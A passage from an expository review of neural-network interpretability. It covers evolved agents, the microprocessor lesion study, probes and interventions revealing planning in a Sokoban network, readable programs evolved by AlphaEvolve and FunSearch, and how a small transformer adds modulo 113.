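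The foragers' memory-driven command neuron would probably count as a representation under this definition. When it is off, the agent is more likely to be in the food zone, which the other sensors can't detect unless the zone's border is marked and within view.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami evolved agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. With only four on-off sensors, the agents had to compare readings from at least two moments, so they needed memory. They ran 200 searches with neural networks and 200 with "Markov brains", in which evolved logic gates connect on-off units. Over 10,000 generations, average R rose in both types. By the end, 18 Markov brains made no mistakes in 80 trials, while the best neural networks got 77 right.

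Among the 200 final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to score better (the rank correlation was 0.55). The neural networks showed no such relation (−0.10, which could easily be chance). The team concluded that R increases with fitness regardless of network type. That is true of the averages over the generations, but only the Markov brains provide evidence that agents with more representation do better than others of the same type. Even a Markov brain with high R may not use the information it represents, as with some interneurons in Fitzpatrick's agent. The same caution applies to the probes that researchers now train on much larger networks.

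The team also worked out exact logical rules for one of the perfect Markov brains. Eight formulas, built from AND, OR and NOT, specify what each of its eight active inner and motor units will do next. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami still call such designs epistemically opaque. Like the 16 equations of Beer's agent, the formulas describe the brain exactly but don't yet explain it. Nobody went on to trace what the rules do while a block falls, as Beer did for his agent, so this brain may still be explainable.

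### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

All these tools share a weakness, which is that nobody knows the right answer for a brain or an evolved network, so the results can't be checked against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had already photographed the chip, traced all its wiring and built a simulation that reproduces the state of every transistor.

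The simulated chip ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which stood in for an animal's behaviours. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the game got far enough to draw its first picture. In 1,565 cases, all three games still did. Disabling any of another 1,560 transistors stopped all three, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

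The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding two numbers. A transistor mattered for only one game because that game happened to need it before its first picture and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that each mattered for only one behaviour might call some of them *Donkey Kong* neurons, but Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading".

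The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly sets brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them falls far short of showing that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

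This result is worrying for the study of evolved controllers, because the processor should have been the easier case. Its designers gave it clear modules, it has only one type of transistor, and the experimenters could record everything. If standard methods can't find modules that are known to exist, then finding none in an evolved network is weak evidence that it has none.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

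Jonas and Kording themselves give some of the replies. They examined only how three games start up, and say the lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. For instance, if it had repeated one addition, the lesions that made the sum wrong would have shown where the adder was. They could also have looked for an adder if they had first hypothesised that the chip contained one. The forager study had both advantages. The team measured separate aspects of behaviour, not just whether the agent still worked, and moved the food to test whether the command neuron responded to place or to meals.

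Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied the problem of single lesions. They evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*, with 12 inputs and one output neuron for each of six actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 1,652 for humans and 148 for random play.

When the researchers made one lesion at a time, removing output neuron 0, which stands for doing nothing, barely affected the score. But cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though removing the whole neuron removes that connection too. Shapley values based on 1,000 sampled orders ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and its self-connection first among the connections. A connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0 had a large negative Shapley value, though it had looked harmless when the researchers cut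 it alone.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found out why by following the signals between these parts. The input excites neuron 0, and the inhibitory self-connection limits that excitation. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 wins the competition between the actions too often, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the input connection as well restores the score. This explains the paradox, but not why neuron 0 itself ranks first, since removing it should also stop it from winning.

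Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that a Shapley value "by default does not reveal mechanisms" and treat it as a guide to where to look. Kording has since worked on the method himself, in the language-model study. Dixit and colleagues also say that the method shows what the units do, not how they do it.

Testing combinations would probably not have been enough to explain the processor. It might have revealed backups among the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter. But if a game depends on all of the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped everything, and on no others, each would get 1/1,560 of the credit, whether it belonged to the adder, the clock or the instruction decoder. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to measure something more specific than whether the game starts, such as whether the chip still adds correctly.

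## A network trained to push boxes, and the plans found inside it

The circle-catching agent's controller had 47 adjustable numbers. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has about 1.29 million, which were set by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Nobody gave networks of this design a planning algorithm, but they behave as if they plan. Researchers have since found plans inside these networks and worked out much of how one network builds its plans.

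### A game in which some mistakes are permanent

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One careless push can make a level unsolvable. Even pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can be a mistake if it blocks the way for another box.

The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The network trains on 900,000 levels and is tested on separate ones, so memorising solutions doesn't help much. Researchers at DeepMind also made harder sets by keeping only levels that trained networks had failed to solve. During training, the network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

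### Planning judged by behaviour

A conventional planning program has a model of a game's rules and uses it to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks with no such model and no procedure for trying out moves. The researchers took a "behaviourist approach", asking whether the networks had the abilities expected of a planner, regardless of how they worked internally.

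The best all-round network solved 99% of the ordinary test levels after a billion training steps, while a rival system with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84%. With seven boxes instead of four, the best network's performance fell by only 3.5%. In the most suggestive result, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the player was held still for up to ten steps at the start, which let the network keep computing with the same view of the board. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve when given the same extra steps.

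Planning would explain all this, but so would a large collection of learned rules of thumb that take several rounds of computing to apply. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same design to find out which explanation was right.

### Reading a route from the network's activity

The core of the network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Each layer updates the numbers at a square using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. This is a bit like Conway's Game of Life, except that training sets the rule and the numbers vary continuously. The layer does this with a small grid of weights called a kernel, which is the same for every square. All three layers run three times per move, for nine rounds of updates.

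Because the channels match the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that the numbers at a square would indicate what was going to happen there. They trained probes, simple models that read a given quantity from a network's activity, to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each prediction could be up, down, left, right or never. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square itself and had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible predictions.

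A probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input helped a lot with the raw board but hardly at all with the network's activity. The network had apparently already collected the relevant information at each square.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If the player pushes boxes across eight of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right about the other 56, or 87.5%, without identifying any pushes. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted pushes that happen and R is the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the 1.29-million-parameter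 network and tested probes on hard levels. The F1 score was 86.4% for the boxes' directions and 72.3% for the player's. The box probe could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

The probes' outputs, drawn on the board as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first few rounds of computation. Some parts grew forward from the boxes, while others grew backward from the targets. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor that it would have blocked, cutting the player off from another box. A few rounds later, a longer route that worked had replaced it.

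### Information that is present and information that is used

Some neurons in Fitzpatrick's agent carried information that hardly affected its behaviour, and the same could be true of any information a probe detects. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which studies a language model choosing moves on a board, states, "Feature presence does not establish feature use". An intervention can show whether the network uses the information.

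Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one, and tried to make the agent take the longer one. The routes were for the player in some levels and for a box in others. The team added the pattern of activity that the probe associated with "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

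| Route changed | Layer | Probe's patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some of the random patterns worked often and others hardly ever, so the last row is the clearest comparison. Bush and colleagues marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. This would be hard to explain if the arrows merely reflected a decision made elsewhere in the network.

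These levels were easy, though, and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on 24,000 data points from hard levels, changing the intended direction at a single square. For boxes, the change worked 49.3% of the time, and some of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. For the player's direction, the two figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

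The player's route was therefore fairly easy to read but very hard to change, and the probe's F1 score of 72.3% did not show how hard changing it would be. In hard levels, the planned pushes probably determine most of where the player goes. Bush and colleagues tested changes to the player's route in levels where the player was free to walk either way, which would explain why their changes worked so much better.

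### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent also often walked in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box. The agent loses points for every step, so this looks like a flaw that training should have removed.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave the network time to compute, since this version of the agent couldn't stand still. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. The plans the probe read were worse than usual at the start of a circle. Their F1 score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside circles.

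The team then held the player still for six steps at the start of levels, which eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that were penalized less for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. The explanation covers most circles, though a minority may still be accidental.

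It also clarifies the 2019 result about extra computing steps. In levels the agent solved only with extra time, it would have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show what the plan is, but not how the network arrives at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found they could read much of the plan directly. In one channel, for example, the numbers are high at squares from which the player will push a box to the right. The team labelled 20 such channels for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight mark things such as targets, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no pattern the team could identify.

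To test the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute them from the latest view of the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

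The team also changed the channels directly to redirect the agent, again counting any alternative direction as a success. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the player channels. They conclude that the earlier probes had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. The player result supports this well, since the probe's success rate was only 20.7%. The box result is weaker evidence, since the probe's rate was 82.5% and the margins of error overlap.

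The network grows a route through the kernels that connect its path channels. Suppose the channel for rightward pushes is active at some square. A box pushed right from there lands on the next square, so one kernel activates the channel at that square too, which extends the route forward. Another kernel activates it at the square to the left, because a box travelling right must have come from there. This extends the route backward from a target. Other kernels add turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.

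Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from growing through them. If two directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the other and only the stronger one stays active. To test this, the team built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going either down and then right or right and then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. After the team removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active.

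Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel, where the earlier push can't suppress it, and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has left the square.

### One level, step by step

For example, in a level of 20 by 20 squares that the team designed, the network first activates path channels next to the box and the target, and the route starts growing from both ends.

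The part of the route growing backward from the target reaches a junction, where a box could arrive from above, moving down, or from the left, moving right. The channels for both directions become active, but the "down" channel continues the existing line and gets the stronger signal. It suppresses the "right" channel, and the route grows upward.

At the top, the route meets a wall, switches to a channel for rightward pushes and continues until it reaches a dead end at another wall. That wall produces strong negative activity in the channel, and the kernels that extend routes forward now carry this activity back along the route. This weakens "down" at the junction, so "right" is no longer suppressed, and a new branch grows from there and joins the part coming from the box. By step 28 the plan is correct.

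The kernels that extend a route also erase it when the signal they carry is negative, so the network has no separate procedure for abandoning a bad route. If this is right, making the negative activity at the wall positive should prevent the erasing. When the team did this, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

The researchers repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade beside a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because those channels also go negative when directions compete.

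### What the mechanism predicts

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that this mechanism does not measure the length of a route. The network usually chooses short routes because they are complete sooner, and the first complete route suppresses the others. It should therefore choose a long route over a short one if the long one has a head start. To test this, the team made a special level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both partly drawn. When each route was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. This is only one level, but it is a good test because an agent that compared lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

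The mechanism also explains a failure the team already knew about. In 2024 they tested the network on larger boards with long zigzag corridors. It solved every one up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onward, however much extra computing time it had. In 2025 they found that activity faded as a route got longer, so the two ends never met on these levels. Training had used only small boards, where the kernels didn't have to carry a signal very far.

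To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each square passes on 85% of the activity it receives. After 15 squares, 9% is left. If we multiply the kernels by 1.2, each square passes on 102%, and the signal no longer fades. If we multiply them by 1.4, each passes on 119%, and any stray signal grows until it reaches the limits of the network's units.

The team did multiply the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2. Without any retraining, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. At 1.4, according to the paper's appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic. (The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked.)

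The network's original output stage accepts only boards of the size used in training, so for larger boards the team replaced it with a small probe that agreed with the original about 78% of the time. The probe may therefore cause some of the failures on large boards. It can't be the main cause in these levels, though, because strengthening the kernels fixed them while the probe stayed the same.

### Does the network search?

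In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning that it does not produce several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had looked for a signal representing a plan's value and found none. But the 2025 analysis found several routes competing in the same channels, with each route's own activity determining whether it survived. As with the microprocessor, failing to find a part was weak evidence that nothing in the network did that part's job.

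The team now calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and compares the path channels to a value function, which estimates future reward. The evidence that the network plans is strong, but the comparison with a value function is looser, as the team partly acknowledges. The network loses points for every step, so an estimate of reward should be lower for longer routes, but the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect route length.

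### What remains undescribed

The team says it has only partly reverse-engineered the network. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The team does not explain when the agent switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan wins, and the team could not identify why.

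The team also mostly ignored the cell state, a second kind of memory in each layer. Replacing what it carried over from the previous move with an average lowered performance by 21%, so it evidently matters in some levels. The 21 unlabelled channels may matter too.

The general design seems reproducible. The team trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and mutual inhibition in most. They checked these networks in much less detail than the first, using an imperfect automatic labelling method. Other types of network may work differently. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents that carry activity over from one move to the next with agents that don't. The best agent with this memory had four layers and outperformed the best one without it, which had eight. This makes sense if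 an agent without memory has to rebuild its plan at every move.

### Can AI systems do this analysis?

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could repeat the work of Bush and colleagues. They gave a group of six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. The agents worked without web access or human help. Du and Chung had divided the original findings into 11 parts, and the agents rediscovered 8.33 of them on average.

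They did better at reading information from the network than at changing its behaviour, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data. But other research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory alone can't explain the result.

### Chess and robots

Researchers have begun to analyse larger game-playing networks in a similar way. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level even without searching through moves. They trained simpler substitute layers that break the network's activity into thousands of features. A chess player can recognise many of these features, such as "squares this bishop can reach".

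In one position, White's queen can give checkmate in one move. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a slightly higher one. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. Switching off only the feature that registers this pawn raised it to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues say the pawn made the network overvalue defence. The pawn's role is well established, but the rest of the explanation is weaker. When they changed the features that supposedly link the pawn to the choice of move, the probabilities shifted by only two to four percentage points, which leaves most of the jump of more than 60 points unexplained.

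*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this kind of research "significantly underexplored" for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) points out that people watching such a robot can see its gripper close short of a bowl, but not why.

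*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) found that two of these networks combine the image and the instruction into a representation of the target object's location. In one of them, the researchers kept only the layers that pass this information to the part that controls movement. This cut computation by a third, and the robot succeeded about as often as before. The researchers could make clean comparisons only at the start of a task, when the robot is always in the same position and both objects are in view, so they may have missed whatever the network computes while the robot is grasping something.

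## A scheduling rule evolved as readable code

Researchers had to take the Sokoban network apart to find out how it plans. Another approach is to evolve code that people can read. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, including a rule only a few lines long for placing jobs in Google's data centres. Anyone who can work with fractions can follow every choice the rule makes, but it is harder to explain why it does better than other rules.

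### Language models in place of random mutation

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary algorithm in which language models propose changes to programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration from a database of scored programs, and puts them all into a prompt. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs and scores the new program, and stores it as a possible parent if it is promising.

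A random change to a program's text usually breaks it, whereas a language model can propose changes that make sense to a programmer. The model may also give a reason for an edit, but the reason doesn't affect the score. An edit can survive because it helps in some other way, so the stated reason is at best a hypothesis about why the program works.

The results are still hard to predict, even for someone who knows the exact prompt that produced them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four similar systems. They took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's.

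### One job and two machines

Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, it can't take more jobs, and what remains is stranded. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, then ranks them using a score, among other objectives. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the score, and it produced this formula:

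score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 16 cores, 64 GB | 5 cores, 64 GB |
| c | 4/16 = 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
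| m | 16/64 = 0.25 | 16/64 = 0.25 |
| c + m | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| m/c + c/m | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.31 + 3.20 = 3.51 |
| Score | −2.50 | −4.56 |
| Free after the job | 12 cores, 48 GB | 1 core, 48 GB |

The job goes to machine A. On machine B, the job would have left 48 GB of memory free but only one core to use it. Most of the difference in score comes from m/c + c/m, which penalises a mismatch between the job and the machine. This sum equals 2 + (c − m)²/(cm), so it is 2 when c and m are equal and larger otherwise. The rest of the difference comes from c + m, which penalises using up a large share of a machine.

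AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and tested candidates in a simulator using past records of jobs and machines. The new rule also beat the old one on more recent records that the search had not used, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

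Novikov and colleagues say they chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also point out that the rule can't send a job to a machine that is unable to run it, because Borg has already excluded such machines. This useful safeguard comes from how Borg uses the score, so it would protect equally well against a bad neural network.

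### What the formula explains

An engineer can fully explain each ranking and work out rankings that nobody has tried. The job would exactly fill a third machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free, stranding nothing, but that machine scores only −4, far below machine A. A machine with 4 cores and 24 GB free scores slightly better, at −3.83, even though the job would strand 8 GB there. This is surprising in a rule meant to prevent stranding. It happens because the c + m penalty is smaller for machines with more free space. When c is 1, lowering m from 1 at first reduces that penalty by more than it increases the penalty for mismatch.

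Each share in the published code is what the job needs divided by what is free, so c + m favours machines with room to spare. But the shares are named "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", which could lead a reader to take them for the amounts left over and conclude that c + m favours machines the job nearly fills. The Sussex team had a similar problem with C1, whose most important unit still carried the label of a whisker.

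None of this explains why the formula performs better than its rivals on Google's jobs. Perhaps most jobs are small compared with the free space, so c + m hardly matters and the mismatch almost entirely determines which machine gets each job. In that case c + m might be a useless leftover, like those the Sussex team pruned from its networks, or it might help by keeping some room free on every machine. Engineers could find out by deleting c + m and running the simulator again, or by changing the mix of jobs. Novikov and colleagues report no such experiments.

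Reading the formula can't replace these tests, because each placement changes what is free for the next job. One placement takes a minute to calculate by hand, but finding the rule's effect on thousands of jobs requires simulation, much like finding the later steps of Conway's Game of Life.

### A structure found by reading a program

Reading a program evolved by FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, did teach people something new. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues published the work in December 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. With two coordinates, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. With eight, the largest known had 496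 of the 6,561 points until FunSearch evolved a program that builds one with 512.

The team also evolved programs for a related kind of set that serves as a building block for cap sets with many coordinates. When they read one of these programs, they noticed an unexpected symmetry. The twelve coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within a group left the whole set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases manageable and led to a better result. The symmetry is useful because people can state it without the program and apply it elsewhere. It would have been much harder to see in a bare list of the set's points.

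### Programs that experts could read but not understand

FunSearch also evolved programs for bin packing, a simpler relative of Google's scheduling problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule called BestFit chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's programs beat BestFit on certain kinds of items, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by trying to explain the bin-packing programs.

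One program, c12, packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of size 150. Herrmann and Pallez reduced its list of conditions to a simple policy. If an item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the program puts it there. Otherwise, it picks a bin where the item would leave more than 21 units, opening a new one if necessary. Ten lines of the program make no difference, because they only rank bins that it never chooses.

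Herrmann and Pallez explain the policy using facts about the items that are not in the code. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 10 units left can never be filled. It is better to wait for an item that fits more tightly, provided enough items are still to come. They found that c12 used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit with 500 items but did worse with fewer than 90.

The other program, c14, has a few lines but was much harder to understand. It scores each bin using a formula with squares and cubes, then subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez gave up explaining it from the code alone and compared its choices, item by item, with those of a simpler rule. They found that c14 usually opens a new bin unless an item fits exactly or would leave more than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They write that this analysis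 was "no different from what would have been required" for a black box.

They then built the shared idea into a rule with two adjustable thresholds. With well-chosen thresholds, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14, and it also worked for other distributions of item sizes. This is good evidence that the thresholds explain the advantage over BestFit, but weaker evidence about c14, since their description of that program still differs noticeably from some of its choices. They also admit that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs.

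The evolved programs themselves did not transfer well. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found this by testing five such programs on a wide range of bin-packing problems, and Herrmann and Pallez later confirmed it.

### Longer programs and tuned numbers

The scheduling rule is unusually short. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. An engineer can also select for simplicity, for example by having a language model grade it, but selecting only for performance does not guarantee a program that a person can follow.

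In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, programs for mathematical problems typically grew by a third, and the number of numerical constants in them rose by 70%. Programs for coding contests, which started out long, stayed about the same length. Around 30% of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

Much of the late improvement on the mathematical problems may have come from better constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants, with 24 tests for each program. Thirteen then did at least as well as the best program of the whole run. Some evolved programs are therefore easier to explain, because their structure was already in place and only the numbers changed, though a reader can rarely tell from a constant why 0.7 works better than 0.5.

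Published successes don't always come with an explanation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean as saying the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips, but the article doesn't describe how the circuit works.

### What readable controllers cost

Several recent studies have evolved controllers as code and compared them with neural networks trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program earned an average reward of 144, while a network with about 10,000 parameters earned 214. However, the program succeeded in 70% of landings and the network succeeded in 60%. They scored programs on ten landings at a time, and if these percentages also come from ten landings,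 they differ by only one landing. The difference in average reward is probably more reliable.

Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of the program, with comments that divide the descent into high, middle and low altitude. But the "low altitude" lines in the printed code run at any height if no earlier line has chosen an action. Anyone who read only the comments would therefore predict the wrong action for an upright craft high above the ground, sinking at a speed of 0.5. The high-altitude lines allow speeds up to 1.0, but a line meant for touchdown would fire the main engine.

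This is a reason to be cautious about readers' own impressions. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the evolved controllers. The students said they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. A better test would have asked them to predict what a controller would do in an unfamiliar situation. In these experiments, the readable programs performed about as well as PPO. On new test cases, they scored 0.82 at landing against PPO's 0.85, and 96.4 at car racing against 94.5.

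Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model repeatedly revise a program after watching it play. The programs beat PPO, which had 20 million steps of practice, on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three. In Pong, one revision raised the score from −8 to +18. The revised program moved the paddle toward where the ball would be five steps later instead of toward its current position. That change could explain the improvement, but the same revision also halved the error that the program tolerated in the paddle's position. Separate tests of the two changes would be needed to find out how much each contributed.

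Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, evolved factory scheduling programs that outperformed neural networks on standard benchmarks. One program chooses among three familiar rules, such as doing the shortest task first, by checking whether weighted sums of five quantities are positive. A manager can see which rule applies and change it, but would struggle to say why one quantity has a weight of 0.79 and another −0.84. Hu, Zhang and Baier also proved that the best possible program gets closer to the ideal schedule as the number of nested conditions increases, but each added condition brings another set of weights and makes the program harder to read.

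## How language models add numbers, and the objection from complexity

An engineer can read the rule that places jobs in Google's data centres, but a language model consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Addition is a good test of whether people can explain such a system anyway. Nobody programs a language model to add. Models learn only to predict the next piece of text, yet they answer most simple sums correctly. An analyst can test a model on thousands of sums, and knows the right answer to each and several methods that would work.

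Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and keeps a long list of values for each token. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Between the attention layers, layers of neurons called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers change each list separately. At the end, the model computes a score for every possible next token and usually outputs the one with the highest score.

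### A small network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer with one attention layer and 512 neurons. They had trained it to add modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The way such networks learn had surprised researchers. The team trained the network on only 30% of the possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it rather suddenly began to answer the other sums correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

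The trained network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using rules from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a small error could make it win. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

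This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the error significantly, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The team also replaced the activity of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency. This raised the error by only 3% and didn't change the share of correct answers.

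The mechanism also explains why performance on new sums jumped suddenly. The rotation method developed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while performance stayed flat. Training also constantly shrinks the weights, and this pressure then removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering. But Nanda and colleagues tracked the method's growth using the five frequencies of the finished network, which nobody could have known beforehand. They say they still can't predict when such a jump will happen.

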